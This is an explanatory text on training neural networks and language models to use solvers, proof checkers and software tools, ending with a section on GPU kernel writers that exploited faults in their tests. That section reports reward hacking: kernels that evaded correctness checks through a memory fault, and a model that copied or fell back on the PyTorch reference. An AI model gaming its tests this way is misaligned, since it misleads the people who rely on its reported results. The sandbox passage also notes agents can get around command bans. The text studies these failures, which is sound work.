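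Pan, Zheng and colleagues penalized their second policy for position error and for high estimated uncertainty, to discourage overconfidence. However, the uncertainty penalty shrinks whenever the estimated uncertainty does, even if the position is wrong, so it does not prevent overconfidence. Only the position-error penalty measures accuracy, and calculating it requires the true position.

An independent sensor such as satellite positioning can expose some errors if its own data are sound. Sansoni and Tosetti describe attacks in which aircraft went off course because their navigation systems kept adjusting to match false satellite signals.

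## Solvers and proof checkers guided by a network

Unlike a robot in use, which usually can't prove that its map is right, a solver can often prove its answer by returning a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. A network that guides such a solver can make strange choices without making the checked answer less reliable. But the check doesn't show whether the problem itself was stated correctly, and networks now write problem statements too.

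### An integer program small enough to solve by hand

An *integer program* asks for whole numbers that make some total as large or as small as possible within given limits. Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs. A table takes 4 sheets of wood and 2 hours of work, and a chair takes 1 sheet and 3 hours. The workshop has 14 sheets and 9 hours, and earns 10 on each table and 3 on each chair:

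maximize 10x + 3y

subject to 4x + y ≤ 14 (wood) and 2x + 3y ≤ 9 (hours), where x and y are whole numbers, zero or more

*Branch and bound*, the standard exact method for such problems, begins by dropping the whole-number rule. This leaves a *linear program*, which solvers handle efficiently. Its best plan is 3.3 tables and 0.8 chairs, for a profit of 35.4. That plan breaks the whole-number rule, but its profit is a useful upper bound because no whole-number plan can earn more.

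The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two. If it picks the tables:

- With at most 3 tables, the best plan is 3 tables and 1 chair, which earns 33.
- With at least 4 tables, the workshop needs 16 sheets of wood, so no plan exists.

If it picks the chairs instead:

- With at least 1 chair, the best plan is again 3 tables and 1 chair, which earns 33.
- With no chairs, the best plan is 3.5 tables, which earns 35. A whole-number plan better than 33 could still exist here, so the solver has to split again. At most 3 tables earns 30, and at least 4 is impossible.

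Each linear program is one node in a search tree. Splitting on the tables first takes three nodes and splitting on the chairs first takes five, but both trees end with the same plan.

The smaller tree also supplies a certificate. The number of tables is either at most 3 or at least 4, and 4 tables need too much wood. With at most 3 tables,

10x + 3y = (2x + 3y) + 8x ≤ 9 + 24 = 33

Anyone can check this line without knowing how the solver chose its splits. A policy that picked variables at random would produce a longer proof of the same answer. It would also take more time, and on a large problem the solver might not finish. Even then, branch and bound can usually report the best plan found so far and a limit on how far it is from the best possible one, such as 2%.

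### Learning which variable to split on

*Strong branching* is the rule that most consistently produces small trees. Before each split, it solves the two linear programs that would result from splitting on each candidate variable, then picks the variable that tightens the bound most. In the workshop example, it would solve four linear programs and pick the variable for tables. With 1,000 candidates, it would solve 2,000 linear programs to make one choice.

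Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to imitate strong branching without solving the extra linear programs that strong branching requires. The network takes the problem as a graph, with a point for each variable and each constraint, and a line between a variable and every constraint it appears in. This lets the same network handle problems of any size. They trained it on 100,000 strong-branching decisions for each of four types of problem. On new problems, its first choice matched strong branching's between 57% and 71% of the time.

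They then put the network inside SCIP, an open-source solver, and compared it with SCIP's hand-written rule. The largest test problems were three or four times the size of those used in training. The table gives average solving times in seconds, with a limit of one hour per problem.

| Problem | Training size, SCIP's rule | Training size, network | Largest size, SCIP's rule | Largest size, network |
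|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 9.0 | 6.6 | 1,677 | 1,490 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 2.7 | 1.9 | 136 | 114 |
| Facility location | 26.6 | 22.1 | 632 | 563 |
| Maximum independent set | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2,046 | 2,024 |

The network's advantage shrank as the problems grew. On set covering, it cut solving time by 27% at the training size and 11% at the largest. On the largest independent-set problems, it finished 29 of 100 runs within the hour, compared with 42 for SCIP's rule. Gasse and colleagues saw a further drop on even larger problems, though a network trained on medium-sized problems did well on those.

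A smaller search tree doesn't always mean a shorter solving time. On set-covering problems of the training size, strong branching needed only 17 nodes but took 17.3 seconds, while the network needed 134 nodes but took 6.6 seconds because it made each choice much faster. Gasse and colleagues found that a larger network made slightly better choices but took longer overall.

Scavuzzo, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning to Branch with Tree MDPs* that imitating strong branching limits how well a network can perform. Strong branching succeeds partly because it solves extra linear programs, which can reveal early that a branch is impossible, and a network that copies only its choices misses this benefit. Strong branching can also be a poor rule to imitate, since for one family of problems its trees can have exponentially more nodes than those of a rule designed for the problem.

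Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher. Scavuzzo and colleagues give a reward of −1 for every node, so the total reward is minus the size of the tree. But the solver has to finish a problem before the size is known, and a bad policy builds huge trees, so training is slowest at the start, when the policy is worst.

The tree's structure helps with assigning credit. Suppose a split on the right side of the tree leads to 6 further nodes, after which the solver works through 40 nodes on the left. The score-function estimator in its usual form counts every later reward and gives the split −46. Scavuzzo and colleagues count only the nodes below the split, which gives −6:

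∇J = average over trees of Σᵢ ∇log p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) × (sum of the rewards below node i)

where sᵢ is the subproblem at node i and aᵢ is the split chosen there.

This formula assumes that the two sides of the tree don't affect each other. Normally they do, because a good plan found on the left lets the solver discard nodes on the right. Scavuzzo and colleagues remove this dependence by giving the solver the best possible value at the start of training, which requires solving each training problem once beforehand. On five types of synthetic problem, their policy learned faster and ended up with better rules than one trained with the usual credit assignment.

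Earlier attempts had succeeded only in narrow conditions. Scavuzzo and colleagues describe one that used evolution strategies and beat imitation learning on closely related problems but not on more varied ones. *SORREL* (2024) learns first from the decisions of existing heuristics and then from its own search. Standard theory expects each action to lead to one new state, but a split creates two subproblems, so *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) treats the whole tree as the state.

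### A substitute gradient for a solver

A network can also supply the numbers in the problem. For example, it might estimate from a picture of some terrain how difficult each square is to cross, and a conventional algorithm would then find the path with the lowest total difficulty. A small change in the estimates usually leaves the path unchanged, so the gradient is zero, as it was for the compiler's inlining choice.

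Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, construct a useful gradient by running the solver a second time. Let w be the estimated costs, y the solver's answer and L the loss. The method changes the costs in the direction that penalizes the mistakes in y, solves again, and compares the two answers:

w′ = w + λ × (rate at which L changes with y)

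substitute gradient = −(1/λ) × (y − y′)

where y′ is the solver's answer for w′ and λ sets the size of the change.

Suppose routes A and B have estimated costs w = (2, 3). The solver picks A, so y = (1, 0), but B's true cost is lower. The loss counts wrong entries, so it is 2, and its gradient with respect to y is (1, −1). With λ = 2, the new costs are w′ = (4, 1), and the solver picks B, so y′ = (0, 1). The substitute gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), so gradient descent raises the estimated cost of A and lowers that of B.

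In effect, the method replaces a jump with a ramp. The true loss depends only on the gap between the estimates, the cost of B minus the cost of A, and jumps from 0 to 2 when the gap becomes positive. The replacement function is

f_λ(w) = f(y′) − (1/λ) × (cost of y − cost of y′)

where f is a straight-line approximation of the loss and both costs use the original w. In the example, this function rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the gap grows from 0 to 2λ. With λ = 2, the ramp covers gaps up to 4, so the current gap of 1 lies on the slope. With λ = 0.4, it ends at 0.8, and the gradient is zero again. A larger λ gives a gradient in more situations, but the ramp follows the true loss less closely.

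Vlastelica and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 terrain maps from the video game Warcraft II, using only the correct paths as labels. On new maps of 30 by 30 squares, 94.0% of its paths had the lowest possible cost. A standard image network that predicted the path directly scored 0.0% on the new maps, despite scoring 95.6% on the training maps. In another test, a network learned to find the shortest tour of 40 countries' capitals from pictures of the countries' flags, and in the process learned roughly where the capitals are.

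The method needs only one extra solver run per training example, far fewer than testing each cost separately would require. It works only if the total cost is a weighted sum, and part of the theory does not hold for solvers that return approximate answers. It also assumes fixed constraints, as *A Differentiable Integer Linear Programming Solver for Explanation-Based Natural Language Inference* (2024) points out. A network could therefore learn the profit on a table but not the amount of wood in stock.

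In *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024) rebuild algorithms from differentiable operations inside a language model. This method works best for algorithms with few sequential steps.

The path-finding algorithm does not check the network's cost estimates. If the network underestimates the cost of crossing a swamp, the algorithm returns the cheapest path under the wrong costs, and a certificate would confirm only that the path is cheapest under those costs.

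### Language models that write the problem

Most people who need a solver have a problem described in words rather than formulas. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, trained a language model to translate such descriptions into formulas. The model writes out its reasoning, then the formulas, then a program that passes them to a solver. The solver returns the best value it finds or an error. The reward depends on whether the output follows the required format, whether the program runs, and whether the value matches a reference answer. A second training stage adds a bonus for advanced modelling techniques, only if the answer is correct.

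The model had 7 billion parameters. It averaged 62.1% on five sets of test problems, compared with 37.6% for the model it started from and 61.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. On IndustryOR, one of the harder sets, 96.0% of its programs ran and returned a valid result, but only 33.0% gave the right answer. Apart from any errors in the reference answers, most of the other 63% were valid solutions to a different problem from the one given.

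Suppose the workshop owner also wants at least as many chairs as tables. The correct constraint is y ≥ x, and the best plan is 1 table and 2 chairs, which earns 16. If the language model writes x ≥ y by mistake, the solver returns 3 tables and 1 chair, which earns 33. Every line of the earlier certificate is still valid. The certificate is reason to trust the solver's answer to the formal problem, however strange the policy that found it, but it does not show that the formal problem matches what the owner wanted.

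The reward can miss such mistakes too. Chen and colleagues had no correct answers for their training problems, so they used a language model to attempt each one in ten roles. They then chose the reference answer by a vote based on each program's best value, whether it maximized or minimized, and how many variables of each kind it had. If seven of the ten attempts reversed the chair constraint, the reference answer would be 33, and training would penalize the model for writing the constraint correctly.

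Checking against a correct reference answer can still miss an omission. Suppose the original workshop, without the rule about chairs, has room to store only five pieces of furniture. The best plan has four, so a model that leaves out the storage limit still gets 33 and the full reward. The same formulas would fail in a month when the workshop had more wood and time.

Chen and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour when it wrote formulas and code, but not when it wrote the reasoning before them. Without any such penalty, the share of programs that ran fell from 88.1% to 72.5% on the hardest set, partly because the model added irrelevant constraints from the background story. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) extends the approach to three solvers. For one solver that the model knew less well, training began with a small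 set of translated examples to teach the basic commands.

### AlphaProof and Lean

A proof checker suits this kind of training especially well, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. In Lean, a prover starts with a goal, such as "n² + n is even for every whole number n". It enters a command, and Lean returns the goals that remain or an error. For instance, a command to treat even and odd n separately replaces this goal with two easier ones. The proof is finished when no goals remain. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole proof, so a bad command can waste time but can't make a false statement pass.

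*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find proofs this way. According to Nature Asia (2025), automatic translation into Lean first produced 80 million statements for it to practise on. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written. But in a competition, a mistranslation could mean solving the wrong problem, so people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal.

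By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs on a far larger scale. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which finished in 24 days and wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

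The agents also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved another way.

Lean's kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read all 43.1 million lines, which would take about 16 months without a break at one line per second. But someone has to read the final statement and the definitions it relies on. The statement is short: every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The definitions are much longer. If the definition of "sporadic" accidentally included every group, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a very short proof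 of it.

A reader must also check which assumptions a proof uses. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) already states the same classification formally in Lean, but it includes an axiom that lets the writer omit any proof. The axiom is convenient for stating theorems before anyone has formalized their proofs, but it would make Lean accept any statement, even a false one.

Linking formal statements to their sources makes them easier to check. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a later library of 16 million lines, gives every Lean declaration a tag that leads to the matching passage in the original text. A team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick had formalized four major theorems used in the classification. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, lists judging whether the formal version is faithful to the original text as one of that project's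 four main technical challenges. The team's system stops when it meets a doubtful case and passes it to a person.

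## Language models trained to use general software

A language model can learn to use any program that accepts and returns text, including search engines, code interpreters and a computer's command line. The training method is the same one used for networks that choose compiler settings and video quality, but the range of possible actions is far larger.

### How text becomes an action

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The text has no effect on the outside world until another program treats part of it as a command.

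Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, built a simple version of such a program for searching Wikipedia:

1. The model writes some reasoning and then a query, with a marker on either side of the query.
2. The program detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to a search engine.
3. The program pastes the three best-matching passages into the text.
4. The model continues writing and may search again.

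The run ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four turns. If a turn contains neither a search nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence about rethinking, and the model tries again.

The format of a tool call affects how often models make errors. Many systems use JSON, a standard notation for structured data, and models often make mistakes in it when a call contains quotation marks inside quotation marks. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has a dedicated token for tool calls and a different notation to reduce such errors.

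### Toolformer's filter

In *Toolformer*, an influential early method, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model, without reinforcement learning, to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. They showed the model a few handwritten examples of calls and had it insert its own calls into ordinary web pages. A program ran those calls, and a filter kept the ones whose results made the following text easier to predict.

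One example in Toolformer is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Just before "29%", the model inserted a calculator call to divide 400 by 1,400, which returned 0.29. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without the call and 0.6 with the call and its result. The loss on that token, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, then falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The actual filter combines the loss over several tokens, giving the most weight to those nearest the call. If the loss falls by more than a set threshold, the sentence is added to the training data with the call included. Ordinary next-token training on such sentences then teaches the model to make similar calls.

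On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model's score rose from 7.5% to 40.4%. GPT-3, a model about 25 times as large, scored 14.0% without tools.

The filter measures how well a call helps to predict text, which isn't always the same as being useful. For a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", the model searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and got an irrelevant article about a 1971 pop single, which still lowered the loss. Because the model sampled each call separately, it never learned to feed one tool's output into another or to refine a failed search. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

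Reinforcement learning on final outcomes needs no examples of good tool calls, and it can reinforce any sequence of calls that leads to a right answer. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, a model that instead learns by imitating demonstrations copes poorly when its tools change, because the demonstrations depend on particular versions of the tools.

### One training step

In the shortened run below, Jin and colleagues' trained model answered the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and ..."

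| Text, in order | Who or what wrote it | Counts in the gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | Researchers | No |
| Reasoning, then a search for "Curious fragrance information" | Model | Yes |
| Passage naming Britney Spears | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning, then a search for "Britney Spears birthplace" | Model | Yes |
| Passage naming McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
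| Reasoning, then a search for "McComb, Mississippi location" | Model | Yes |
| Passage about the city | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning, then the answer "McComb, Mississippi" | Model | Yes |

Only the tokens the model wrote should contribute to the gradient, because only those are its actions. A network that operates a compiler never assigns a probability to the compiler's output, so that output doesn't enter the gradient. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a Wikipedia passage returned by a search engine, so standard training code would treat the passage as if the model had written it. Training would then make the model more likely to generate the passage after a successful run and less likely after a failed one.

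Developers prevent this with a *mask*, a list that holds 1 for each token the model wrote and 0 for each token from the tool. Training multiplies each token's contribution by its entry in the list. The passages stay in the input because the model's later choices depend on them. Jin and colleagues' larger model averaged 43.1% on their test questions with the mask and 34.3% without it.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For their main results, Jin and colleagues used PPO, with a second network to supply the baseline. They also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which replaces that network with several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

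advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the fragrance question. The first and fourth find the right city. The second guesses Houston, and the third gives only the singer's name. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The gradient estimate is

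∇J ≈ (1/4) Σᵢ Aᵢ × (average of ∇log p_θ over the tokens the model wrote in attempt i)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i. The update makes every token the model wrote in the first and fourth attempts more likely and every token it wrote in the other two less likely. If the first attempt is the run in the table, its third search gets the same credit as the other two, even though the model already had the answer by then. A sensible first search in the second attempt would be penalized along with the bad guess. As with earlier controllers, only averaging over many attempts sorts this out.

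Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

PPO and GRPO also limit how much a single batch can change the policy. In *Search-R1*, a token stops contributing to an update once its probability has changed by 20% in the direction the update favours. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

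### Search engines and code interpreters

Jin and colleagues trained their models on two collections of questions and tested them on seven. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly. A system that always searched once, using the question itself as the query, got 30.4%, and the same model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine got 27.6%. The gain was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 27.0% to 32.5%.

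The larger model's score fell to 40.0% when each search retrieved five passages instead of three, possibly because the extra passages were often irrelevant. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in some long runs.

A bad query does very little harm in this system because the search engine only reads a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. At worst, the model gets an unhelpful passage and wastes a turn.

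*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model a code interpreter for solving competition mathematics. The model writes code, and the interpreter runs it in a sandbox and returns the output or an error message. To prepare training data for use before reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues took written solutions, replaced the hand calculations with code and its results, and discarded any solution that no longer reached the right answer. During reinforcement learning, the model received +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Feng and colleagues gave no reward for code that ran without errors, to avoid encouraging the model to write pointless code.

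The test was AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.7% | Not reported |
| Warm start only, with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without code, 1,080 steps | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Warm start and reinforcement learning with code, 400 steps | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The version without code had its own warm start, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The model with only the warm start also had access to an interpreter but did no better than the text-only model, so the extra gain came from practice with the interpreter. By the end of training, the model used code on nearly 98% of the problems and had learned to fix its own code after an error message. Its programs were about five times as long as before, and its answers were 40% shorter.

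### What pretraining changed

Unlike the tape controllers of 2015, these models didn't have to find working commands by random search, because pretraining on a huge body of text, including code and manuals, had already taught them roughly what many commands do. Jin and colleagues gave their models a short written instruction that explained the markers, and the models learned to search without any worked examples.

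Schick and colleagues also repeated their method on smaller models. Those with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from the tools, apart from some benefit from Wikipedia search.

Any warm start needs to produce only occasional successes. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training run on 160 programming tasks, chosen because a model with 4 billion parameters had solved each of them at least once in four attempts. Training used groups of five attempts, and a group produces a gradient if it contains both a success and a failure. About 41% of groups do so when the model solves a task one time in ten, compared with 0.5% when it solves a task one time in a thousand.

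Selecting tasks this way also leaves out the ones the model never solves. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones and websites, makes a similar point about imitation training, where the best data reinforced successes the starting model could already produce.

A model's skills can also be tied to a particular interface. The *harness* is the software around a model, including its instructions, its tool definitions and the program that carries out its tool calls. Lambert describes an Nvidia experiment called Polar that trained one model on the same bug-fixing tasks through two harnesses. The model's score rose from 34.6% to 35.2% through a familiar harness and from 3.8% to 26.4% through an unfamiliar one. Much of the second gain probably came from learning to use the harness, since the model could already fix many of the bugs through the familiar one.

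### How laboratories trained tool use in 2026

By 2026, the leading developers of open models were putting most of their effort into building training tasks and environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new post-training algorithm and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and environments. Each task consists of a problem, an environment to work in, and a system that checks the result.

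AI agents build many of the coding tasks themselves:

1. One agent chooses a starting point in an existing software project, designs a change to make and specifies what to test.
2. Another sets up the project in a container, a lightweight kind of sandbox, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector agent looks for errors in the task and for ways to pass the tests without doing the work.
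5. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and the checks start again.

Some of the tests fail on the original program and should pass after the change. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, so they catch changes that break something else. The reward therefore depends on the program's existing behavior as well as the requested feature, but only where the tests check it.

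According to Lambert, Moonshot AI created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training Kimi K3 in this way. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as having 2.8 trillion parameters. A single attempt at a task could include thousands of tool calls, and the sandboxes spent up to 98% of their time idle, waiting for the model's next command.

Long attempts make credit assignment harder, because one reward may have to cover between 100,000 and a million tokens. Training can also erase skills the model has already learned. *Arctic-SWE* found that two public training methods improved quickly at first but became unstable in long runs. Suppose each round of training teaches the model 9% of the skills it still lacks but erases 1% of those it has. The model then levels off at 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90% of the skills, however long training continues. The paper argues that neither more data nor a larger model removes such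 a ceiling.

Training on many kinds of task at once is also difficult because each batch contains only a few examples of each kind. Lambert says a common solution is to train a separate expert model for each field and then train one model to imitate the experts. This method raised the score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on a test of command-line work from 44.5% to 54.0%.

### From a narrow to an open action set

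An action set is *narrow* if the designer can list everything the policy can make a tool do. MLGO's network has two actions, and Compiler-R1 chooses from 125 components. Search-R1 can send any query, but every query only fetches passages from a fixed collection. The designer can check in advance that none of these actions does serious damage.

A *shell* is a program that runs typed commands. Its action set is *open*, since it can start any program on the computer, each with its own commands. The model can also write or download new programs, so the set of possible actions can grow during a task. With a network connection, commands can also reach other machines. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe agents that change files, install software and start services, all of which affect what later commands do. A code interpreter like the one in *ReTool*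 allows much the same range of actions, unless its sandbox restricts them.

An agent with an open action set can get around a ban on particular commands. If a designer blocks the shell's usual command for deleting files, the agent can still write a two-line program that deletes them, overwrite them with empty ones, or install a file manager. LLVM checks that inlining is legal before MLGO's network decides whether to do it, but a shell runs any command that the user account has permission to run, including harmful ones.

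Designers therefore restrict the environment the agent runs in. On DeepSeek's platform, each sandbox limits memory, processor use and running time, and restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. One of Huang and colleagues' examples allows downloads from PyPI, a public library of Python software, but blocks NPM, a similar library for JavaScript. Under this rule, the agent can still install a vast number of programs that nobody on the project has examined.

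The strength of isolation also varies. Containers start quickly, but they share the host computer's kernel (the core of its operating system), so a serious fault inside one can affect other work on the same machine. Small virtual machines have their own kernels and are better isolated, but they use more memory and take longer to start. Huang and colleagues write that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour by agents.

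### Practising on simulated tools

Some tools are too risky or slow for a model to practise on. A model learning to manage email by trial and error would send thousands of mistaken messages to real people. Developers therefore build *simulated tools*, programs that accept the same commands as the real service and return similar responses but affect nothing outside the training system. Kimi K3 practised on imitations of Gmail, Notion and Slack. Developers can also reset a simulated inbox after each attempt, so that the model works on the same problem in every attempt in a group.

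DeepSeek builds its simulated tools from records of how employees and partners used its models at work. The simulations copy the real tools' input formats, output structure and restrictions. When a model fails at a real task, the developers can recreate the situation and train on it.

However, a simulation contains only what its builders put into it. Suppose a simulated email service delivers every message, while the real one rejects large attachments and sometimes delays a message for an hour. Nothing in the simulation would train a model to check that a message arrived, so the model may report a task as finished when it isn't. Pensieve's training in a simulator had a similar drawback.

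The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* says that training on mobile tasks needs real devices because layouts differ between apps and pop-ups often interrupt the work. It also says that agents in use still meet situations that training didn't anticipate. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI trained an earlier model with reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes, explains that the simulator provided speed and scale, while real sandboxes ran code to verify results.

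Mistakes in a simulation also don't harm real people, so sending a message to the wrong customer lowers the reward only if the developers wrote a test to detect it. The model can therefore learn to complete tasks without learning to avoid harmful side effects.

### Longer and looser jobs

Much professional work has no single correct answer. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes 403 training and test tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, browsers and terminals. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. The grader checks a list of conditions for each task, so an attempt can earn partial credit. This makes more of the tasks useful for training. If four attempts meet 8, 6, 9 and 7 of 10 conditions, pass-or-fail scoring gives them all 0 and produces no gradient, while partial credit shows which attempts did better. Training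 still doesn't reward anything the list leaves out.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of real paid freelance projects on which an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

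The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, although the leading agent still fell short on most projects. A freelance brief describes the desired result but leaves the steps to the worker, so these scores are good evidence that agents can carry out long, loosely specified work. The index compares only the finished products, so the scores do not measure how an agent behaved while working.

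## GPU kernel writers that exploited their tests

A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out thousands of similar calculations at once. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a GPU and is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system or of Lean. Neural networks spend much of their running time in kernels for operations such as multiplying matrices. Few engineers can write fast kernels, so researchers have trained language models to write them. Some of these models learned to get high scores by exploiting faults in their tests.

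### How a kernel earns its reward

Much of this work uses KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks from Stanford University. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and the goal is to write kernels that produce the same output faster. Level 1 tasks cover single operations, Level 2 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 whole networks.

*Fusion* saves time by combining a sequence of operations into one kernel. For example, a program might multiply two matrices and then replace every negative number in the result with zero. With two separate kernels, the first writes the product to memory and the second reads it back. A fused kernel replaces the negative numbers before writing the result, which avoids the extra write and read.

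Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs. The model chooses the text of a program. The test software compiles the program, runs it on random inputs, compares its output with the reference and times it. It then returns an error message or the measured speed. The score is

0.3 + (PyTorch's time ÷ kernel's time) if the output is correct, and 0 if it isn't

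If PyTorch takes 6 milliseconds and a correct kernel takes 4, the score is 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8. The model can then revise its kernel, and each version's reward also includes a discounted share of later versions' scores, so a failed first draft earns something if it leads to a good kernel.

A sandbox keeps a crashing kernel from stopping the training run. But kernel generation has no equivalent of LLVM's legality check, which preserves a program's meaning whatever MLGO's network outputs, so if the test doesn't catch an error, the incorrect kernel gets the same reward as a correct one.

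### Why training favours a faulty test

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". Reward hacking follows directly from the score-function estimator, which uses the reward without any information about how it was earned.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three kernels. Two are legitimate and receive rewards of 10 and 6. The third does almost none of the work but triggers a measurement error, so it receives 30. The average reward is 15.3. The gradient on each kernel's logit is the kernel's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which for the first kernel is ⅓ × (10 − 15.3) = −1.8.

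| Kernel | Reward | Gradient on its logit | Probability after one update (step size 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and fast | 10 | −1.8 | 26% |
| Honest but slower | 6 | −3.1 | 23% |
| Sets off the measuring error | 30 | +4.9 | 51% |

One update makes both honest kernels less likely, including the fast one. With a correct measurement, the third kernel would earn 0 and the gradients would be +1.6, +0.2 and −1.8, so training would favour the fast kernel.

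The policy can learn to exploit the fault even if it rarely finds it. If it finds the fault once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each task, the chance that it has found the fault after 100 tasks is about 80%. After that, every update that includes the exploit makes it more common.

### Speedups that disappeared

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used several language models to write kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. Outside users then found that some of the kernels had avoided the correctness check through a memory fault in the evaluation code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Hackster.io, 2025) quotes the company's admission that such a system can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

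Sakana AI's system kept the fastest kernels and asked language models for variations on them, much as *Magellan* did with compiler rules. It didn't train a network on the kernels' scores. A faulty test can therefore mislead any method that selects by score, even one that doesn't use gradients.

The company's researchers later tested a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they excluded the tasks that had exploitable flaws, the average was 1.49 times. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times. Sakana AI's project page now presents the revised paper's summary, without the original claim.

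Baronio and colleagues saw a simpler exploit in early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model often copied the PyTorch reference program, or wrote a broken kernel with an instruction to run PyTorch if the kernel failed. Such a program gives the correct output at PyTorch's speed and scores 1.3, whereas a genuine kernel that is correct but runs at half that speed scores only 0.8.

Training reinforced copying PyTorch more strongly when the model was weaker. Kevin's training used GRPO, which gives each attempt an advantage based on how its score compares with the others in its group. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and one copies PyTorch, the copy's advantage is +3.9. If instead seven fail, one copies PyTorch and eight are genuine kernels that run at 1.5 times PyTorch's speed, the copy's advantage is only about +0.4, and each genuine kernel's is +0.9. This is one reason Baronio and colleagues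 switched to a stronger starting model. They also gave a score of 0 to any program that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or the usual commands for falling back on them.

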